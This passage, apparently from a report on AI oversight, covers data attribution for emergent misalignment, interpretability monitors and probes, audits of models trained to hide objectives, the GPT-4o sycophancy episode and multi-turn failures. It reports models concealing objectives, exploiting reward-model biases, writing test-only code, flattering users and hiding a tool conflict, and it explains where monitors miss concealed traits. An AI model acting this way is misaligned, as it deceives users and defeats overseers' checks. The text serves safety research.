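Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough to score 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors. They first applied it to emergent misalignment, with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. The score separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 86.5% in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model.

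But those models had already trained on the insecure code. Before that training, the AUC for the same models was 43.1% and 55.2%, close to guessing. The method could help trace a fault after it appears, but here it couldn't have screened the data in advance. This isn't surprising, since the formula holds only for a small step from the model's current state, and thousands of examples move the model a long way. How one example affects the model can depend on what the others have already done to it.

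Screening in advance worked better for a more general problem. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions often makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model that they had not fine-tuned to compare each example in Tulu 3, a popular training dataset, with a collection of unsafe answers. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, then trained three other models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack then got each model to comply with a harmful request.

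| Model | All data | 20% removed by an LLM judge reading the text | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Scoring the examples by their effect helped all three models and left their other abilities largely intact, while reading the text hardly helped. The gain was moderate, and removing more data didn't increase it. When the researchers removed 40% of the data by gradient, the attack succeeded against Llama 39% of the time, about as often as with no filtering.

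### Whether a few examples do the damage

Per-example scoring is most useful if the damage comes from a small part of the data. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson, who fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples selected using gradients. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

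Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, found a similar concentration with a different score. They recorded a model's internal activity when it complied with harmful requests and when it refused them, and took the average difference as a compliance direction, v. If h is the average internal activity over an answer, the score of a training example is

(h(training answer) − h(the model's own answer)) · v.

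A high score means that training on the answer would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The score was tested on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the share of one benchmark's harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with after training.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.75% | 12.75% |
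| 1,000 random examples | 36.75% | 37.00% |
| 1,000 highest-scoring examples | 63.75% | 91.00% |
| 1,000 lowest-scoring examples | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| 10,000 random examples | 23.75% | 79.00% |
| The same 10,000 without the worst 20% | 14.25% | 60.00% |

The contrast between the highest and lowest scores is strong evidence that examples can, to a useful degree, be judged separately before training. But the last row shows a limit. Filtering Alpaca almost restored the original model's safety, while the model trained on filtered Dolly data still complied with harmful requests nearly five times as often as the original. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, some of which contribute more than others.

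Emergent misalignment seems to be spread more widely through the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples ranked most influential lowered that share only to about 40%. Removing the 20% ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%, so the ranking was informative. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that some bad examples misalign a model more than others.

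Yet a random 5% of the career advice produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Because many small subsets can each cause the misalignment, removing any one of them does little to reduce it. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, and Paulo and colleagues note that their scores can't capture interactions between examples.

The economics data would probably be harder still to filter this way, though neither Reddy and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested anything like it. All 200 answers lean the same way, so the 160 left after removing the worst fifth would too. Scoring by effect also requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who trains a model on finance questions has no reason to collect extreme answers about race or revolution.

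The alternative is to test the dataset as a whole, by fine-tuning a trial model on it and comparing its answers with the original model's on many unrelated topics. This finds shifts only on topics that somebody thought to include. Graham and colleagues suggest few-shot prompting as a preview that takes less compute. It would have predicted the left-leaning economics answers well but barely predicted the right-leaning ones.

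## Internal features and traits spread across the network

Developers can question a fine-tuned model on many topics, and they can also look inside it. As a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activity vector. If a trait such as deceitfulness produced a recognisable pattern in these vectors, an overseer could watch for that pattern without having to guess which question would reveal the trait.

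The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often rewrite the vector in terms of features, which are directions or patterns in the activity that they link to concepts. An overseer can then apply element-wise oversight by watching the features one at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If x is the activity vector for one token, then

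x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a fixed vector, d₁ to dₘ are the directions in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how active feature i is. Most fᵢ are zero for any given token. In a sentence about a bribe in Paris, features for French cities and corruption might be active.

Researchers train the autoencoder on activity vectors from a large amount of text. In the standard version, training minimises

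‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, which keeps their number small, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the second term also has unwanted side effects, such as making active features weaker than they should be.

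The directions in a dictionary are unlabeled and can number in the millions, so language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an automated procedure in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short explanation. Another step scores the explanation, for example by testing whether a model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

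Overseeing a model this way means picking features with worrying labels, such as "deception", and setting an alarm for when one of them is strongly active. The alarm works only if the dictionary has a feature for the property, the label is right, and the feature is active whenever the property is present.

### Concepts that no single feature captures

Language models use more than one direction to represent some concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day k on an ideal circle has coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

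| Day | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 0.623 | −0.782 |

The cosine alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday or Thursday from Friday. The sine gives every day a different value, but it puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. A threshold on a weighted sum of the two coordinates can pick out neighbouring days, such as the weekend, but it can't pick out only Monday, Wednesday and Friday, whatever the weights.

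Calculating with days also takes both coordinates. Moving forward from one day to another means adding two angles, A and B:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

For two days after Saturday, A is Saturday's angle and B is the angle for a two-day step, which equals Wednesday's. The new cosine is (−0.223)(−0.223) − (−0.975)(0.975) ≈ 1, and the new sine is (−0.975)(−0.223) + (−0.223)(0.975) = 0, which are Monday's coordinates. Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions like this.

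A dictionary can give each day its own feature, and seven features are enough to name the day. In this example, that may lose less than it first seemed. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between, whereas Engels and colleagues thought the circle also represented the time between one day and the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved the activity by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as adding "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the activity partway towards the next day, the model's guess about when a train would leave hardly changed. The seven features would therefore capture the states, but their labels would not show how the states are ordered.

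The penalty on active features can hide a concept too. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular unit directions s and t. If the activity for "short" is s + t, both features are active at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature along (s + t)/√2 would reconstruct the same activity at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature whose direction includes s, and the feature for words beginning with S stays inactive on "short". David Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it feature absorption.

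Similarly, an overseer could have a "deception" feature that works in every test but stays inactive on one kind of deception because that kind has its own feature. A concept can also split, so a large dictionary might have no general feature for deception, only separate ones for lies in business letters, bluffing in card games and so on. In principle both problems are missing checks, since an overseer could watch all the relevant features, but somebody has to find out which ones they are.

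The features don't capture all of the network's activity. The reconstruction x̂ is approximate, and if a trait shows up only in the remainder, x − x̂, every feature looks normal. Even a dictionary that accounts for 95% of the variation in activity can still miss a trait that accounts for 1%. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

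### Faults in the links between features

Even a complete and correctly labelled dictionary of features would leave out how the features affect one another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

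The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each feature influenced the answer. The model had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Both features are harmless and could be active together in an honest reply that mentioned the two numbers. The problem was which feature determined the answer and what the reply left out.

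Drawing and reading such maps takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Links matter even to someone who cares only about single features, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing that feature will change the model's behaviour.

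### Features compared with simple probes

A linear probe does without the dictionary. It multiplies each number in the activity vector by a weight and flags the text if the total is above a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t.

Developers choose the weights by training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The resulting score is a weighted sum, like the score from a medical rubric, but it is computed from the whole vector, including any part a dictionary would fail to reconstruct.

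A probe that adds up many of a network's internal numbers can easily detect a trait that is spread across the entire network and almost invisible in any single number. Suppose a trait shifts each of 10,000 numbers by 0.05 standard deviations, and the numbers otherwise vary independently. A detector that reads one number has an AUC of about 51%, barely better than guessing. The sum of all 10,000 shifts by 10,000 × 0.05 = 500, and its standard deviation is √10,000 = 100. That shift of five standard deviations gives an AUC above 99.9%. Adding the numbers up would still not detect the exclusive-or, unless the network had already computed it and stored the result.

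In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary probes with autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They tested both on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training examples. The probes were nearly perfect, and the features did worse. The team had expected the features to do better on these jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

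No single feature could separate even the training examples. About twenty features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. A probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ also did worse than one trained on x, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the evidence of harmful intent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked at many more detection tasks, including ones with few or mislabeled examples. On average, the feature-based probes did worse than ordinary ones in every setting. They did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that several promising results disappeared once the researchers had tried hard enough to find a good simple method for comparison.

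The same study also lists successes by other groups, which used autoencoder features to help remove a bias from a classifier, find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of text when labelled examples were scarce. Each success was a single example, and the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

Smith and colleagues' team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. But probes have a serious limitation too. They need labelled examples of the property, so they can't discover a fault that nobody suspects. Comparisons on known categories are therefore weak evidence of whether a dictionary helps with unexpected ones.

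### Broad traits that one direction controls

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers have found single features that strongly control it, even though it seems like a trait that no single feature would capture.

OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the activity of autoencoder features before and after a model was fine-tuned on bad data. The researchers then tested the features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activity while the model writes:

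x → x + αdᵢ.

Feature 10 was the most effective at making the original model misaligned. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and, among jailbreaks, on those meant to change which character the model is playing. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a type of character more than any particular fault.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. Steering could also return misaligned models almost to their original level of alignment. The team searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. But misaligned training changed a whole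 group of features, making those related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation more active and those related to safety and to being an assistant less active.

A direction doesn't have to come from a dictionary. A persona vector, like the compliance direction in *DataShield*, is the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a misalignment direction taken from one fine-tuned model also worked on models trained on other bad data. If v is such a direction, scaled to length 1, then

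x → x − (v · x)v

removes it from the activity, and doing so greatly reduced the misalignment.

These experiments are good evidence that a broad trait can have a simple internal form. A developer who knows the direction can monitor the trait by tracking one number. But the researchers found their features and directions by comparing aligned models with models they already knew were misaligned. Removing a direction also shows only that these models depended on it. A model with a different fault, or one that had learned to conceal its aims, might not use the same direction.

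### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit examines a whole model for aims that its developers don't know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can succeed. They trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective.

First, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases while concealing why.

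Adding chocolate to a recipe, one of the model's 47 biases, is not alarming by itself. Someone who checked for each bias separately could find all 47 and still not know that they all came from the model doing whatever it had learned a flawed scoring program would reward.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without such access failed. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI investigator solved the same test in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data helped most. However, Anthropic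 had also used this test to develop the investigator.

The sparse autoencoder's usefulness depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the investigators could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but not with one trained on data that excluded them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with newer investigators and an autoencoder trained only on general text. This autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

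A single feature can therefore represent the whole objective, and to that extent the second autoencoder lacked only a check. But auditors who don't know what they are looking for can't know which documents the autoencoder needs. Concealment may also be spread across many features. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a note by one researcher, found that concealing and confessing replies from a public model of this kind differed in 43 features, some of which reflected ordinary language patterns.

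### Describing the whole activity vector in words

The natural language autoencoder, a tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two language models instead of a list of features. One model writes a description of an activity vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

Investigators using this tool identified the hidden objective without access to the training data. The descriptions helped them connect a bias they had already noticed to its cause, but the investigators didn't find significantly more of the individual biases. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activity, and found the behaviour described there as a known bias of reward models.

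This success has several qualifications. When the researchers applied the tool at a later layer of the network, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the objective behind them. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which their tool is designed to supply. When investigators could search only the first-stage documents, searching was enough and the tool added nothing.

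The descriptions also contain many false details, so the researchers advise readers to rely on themes that recur across several tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes one such tool whose training started with implausible descriptions. The finished tool rebuilt the activity almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate rebuilding is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

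Still, the tool has helped researchers investigate a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native speaker of that language long before it began to reply. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

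### Which tools help on a wider range of models

One planted objective is a narrow basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct.

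| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to write in unusual ways that its training to conceal the behaviour may not have covered. None of them looks inside the model. They did better than chat only when a second language model generated a wide range of prompts for them, and no better when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

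Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. For example, some models criticised proposals to regulate AI. In one version, the investigator exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features added, because features about regulation prompted questions about AI policy. Several other tools exposed it in 14 or 15 attempts.

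In another case, the investigator failed to use a good clue from the features. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. Features about the format of programming contests were active, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In one hidden behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Praise for one researcher's work is unremarkable, so an auditor has to compare replies to different people to see the pattern. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16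 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The test may underrate how useful features are. The investigator saw features from only 50 general prompts, which might not have triggered the hidden behaviour, and a more capable investigator might have learned more from the clues. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each behaviour into its model, and they note that such faults may be easier to find than ones that arise diffusely during ordinary training.

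After Claude models attacked real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It also looked for the source of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in one incident, but could not identify a single root cause.

### Disagreement about studying the parts

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning,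 so overseers who read only a model's text may miss more.

Others think the parts are easier to understand than the recent results suggest. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its natural units and that researchers gave up on them too early. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata says that most neurons in very large language models are now understandable too.

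If that is right, overseers could avoid using a separate dictionary and the problems of absorption and incomplete reconstruction that come with it. They would still have to trace how the neurons work together, because a model can ignore a tool's result, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, even when every neuron is labeled accurately.

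## Chatbot traits and harms that build up over many replies

Overseers also check a model's writing for bad traits, usually by grading one reply at a time. But a tendency that does little harm in any one reply can do a lot over a long conversation.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. In a single-turn evaluation, a tester sends one message and grades the reply. In a multi-turn evaluation, the conversation continues for several turns, and the tester grades the final reply, every reply or the whole conversation. Single-turn tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, because every model can get the same message. In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply.

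Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a colleague is spying on them, and brings it up in message after message. Each time, the model answers that the worry is understandable and could be right. If each reply multiplies the odds in the user's mind by 1.2, then after n replies

odds = (1/19) × 1.2ⁿ.

The first reply raises the user's estimate from 5% to 5.9%. After twenty replies the estimate is about 67%, although no reply added more than five percentage points. A grader who reads only one reply sees a kind and cautious answer. The model knew only what the user had told it, so none of its replies contained new evidence.

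### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

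OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. It tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

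OpenAI gave no figures, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 with one change and by 0.04 with two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 and training starts to favour it. Testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would not reveal the reversal.

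However, OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

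In this case, the testers' overall impression was a better guide than the numbers, but it was vague, and OpenAI doesn't report how often such impressions are wrong. Some of the numbers also came from users choosing between two replies, which means judging each reply as a whole, and those judgements were misleading.

OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among those it used for release decisions, although it had discussed the risk and discouraged sycophancy in its published principles. A set of prompts in which the user is plainly wrong might well have exposed the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests.

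An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the sycophancy to a focus on short-term feedback that didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an encouraging reply that day and regret following it a month later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

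### One instruction split across several messages

Conversations can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took test questions that models usually answer well and revealed them bit by bit. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the details, with the melting last. A model that answers just before the final message will probably say 3 hours, which is reasonable given the details so far, but it then has to change its answer to account for the melting.

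The researchers compared three conditions:

1. The model gets the original instruction in one message.
2. It gets all the pieces of the split version in one message, as a list.
3. It gets at most one piece per message, from a second language model playing the user.

The second condition is the control. If rewording the instruction had lost information or caused confusion, scores would fall there too.

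Researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, giving each instruction in its original form, as a list of pieces in one message, and piece by piece over a conversation. They ran each instruction ten times in each condition. The six tasks were writing code, database queries, commands to other software, maths, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average with the list, but performance fell by 39% in conversation. GPT-4.1's score on database queries went from 93.0 with the original instruction to 86.5 with the list and 46.0 in conversation.

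The scoring favoured the conversations. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best one.

To find out what kind of failure this was, they separated ability from reliability. For each instruction, they took the model's ten scores and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile,
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

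From the first condition to the third, average aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that most of the loss is in reliability.

Their measure of aptitude is generous, though. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, scored 100 or 0. A model that solves one of these problems in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only two runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, not that they usually did.

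Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice helped much less than it did with single messages. One different word early on can lead to a different reply, and then to a different next message. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was also enough to cause the problem in the two models the researchers tested this way.

The paper gives several reasons. Models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers even when those were wrong. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. An experiment with repeated information supports the idea that the earlier conversation makes later answers worse. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

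| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains every piece of the instruction, just as the single message in the second row does. The models still scored 14 to 18 points lower in the last row, so something earlier in the conversation must have made them perform worse.

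Translation was an exception. Neither of the two models tested did worse when given a German document two sentences at a time than when given it all at once. Each sentence can largely be translated separately, so a new message adds to the answer without changing what came before. In the snowball problem, by contrast, the fact about melting changes the whole answer.

### Results for newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the experiment on newer models. The loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and on Python programming some models lost only 10% to 20%.

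Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.137, Grok 4.5 by 0.164 and the older GPT-4o by 0.193. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a single-turn ranking doesn't reliably predict which model's score will drop least in a conversation.

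Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses conversations where the user adds details, corrects them and switches to related tasks, each up to twice. The last message always completes the original test question, so the original answer key still applies. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved when it got the whole question in one message and when the question was completed only at the end of such a conversation.

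| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

All four models lost 16 to 19 points on school maths, which they had almost mastered. The software results are less certain because there were only 50 problems, and GPT 5.5's drop was three problems. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues found that several agents had used up their limit of 100 actions per turn, mostly on searching through the code. These scores therefore reflect the limit as much as whether the models understood the user. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' includes the strongest models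 of late 2026.

The loss isn't inevitable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of it in several open-weight models. Single-turn performance stayed about the same in all but the smallest. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most still did worse in conversation, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Merging the user's messages into one question eliminated the gap with some lookup methods.

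Medical conversations show a similar decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and a judge scored the answers out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on its first answer, 64.3 on its second and 59.0 on its third. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and fell 25 points over the same three answers. A developer who graded only first answers would have thought the two models nearly equal. But the follow-up questions may be harder than the first ones, which could explain the decline. Laban and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same.

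### How a model's earlier replies affect later ones

A model rereads the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, each time it answers. To find out how much those replies matter, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the same model write the last reply again.

On tasks with right or wrong answers, this edit turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Across all tasks, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit helped most on tasks that involved writing commands for other software. It made code worse, perhaps because a model's earlier draft is often worth keeping.

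Some of these reversals are probably chance, because a model that answers again may get a different result even if nothing has changed. Li and colleagues checked this with 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B. Most or all of these conversations had gone badly. Removing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.358 more than rerunning the last step did. So the earlier replies lowered the score in those conversations, though the test doesn't show how often this happens in general.

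The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, and in two thirds of those, several different replacements did. But most individual replacements made no difference, and about one in nine made the outcome worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it mattered. An overseer would therefore have no simple rule for finding the harmful replies to remove. This method identifies them only afterwards, by rerunning the conversation and checking the answer.

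### Safeguards in long conversations

Safety training can also become less effective as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. It gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but may give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many messages.

Unlike in the example of the suspicious user, the late reply here is unacceptable even when read alone, so a check on each reply could catch it. Tests made up of short conversations would miss it because the fault appears only in long ones.

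A user may mention sleeping badly in one message and giving away a pet in another, and ask how to write a will in a third. Each message looks ordinary, which makes the danger harder to recognise, but together they are a reason for concern. OpenAI says in a statement on community safety that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern over a long conversation, or over several, suggests something worse.

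In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates to pick up such gradual signs. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases where users might harm others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These percentages mean little without the rates before the update, because a 52% improvement could be a rise from 50% to 76% or from 5% to 7.6%.

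### Disempowerment in real conversations

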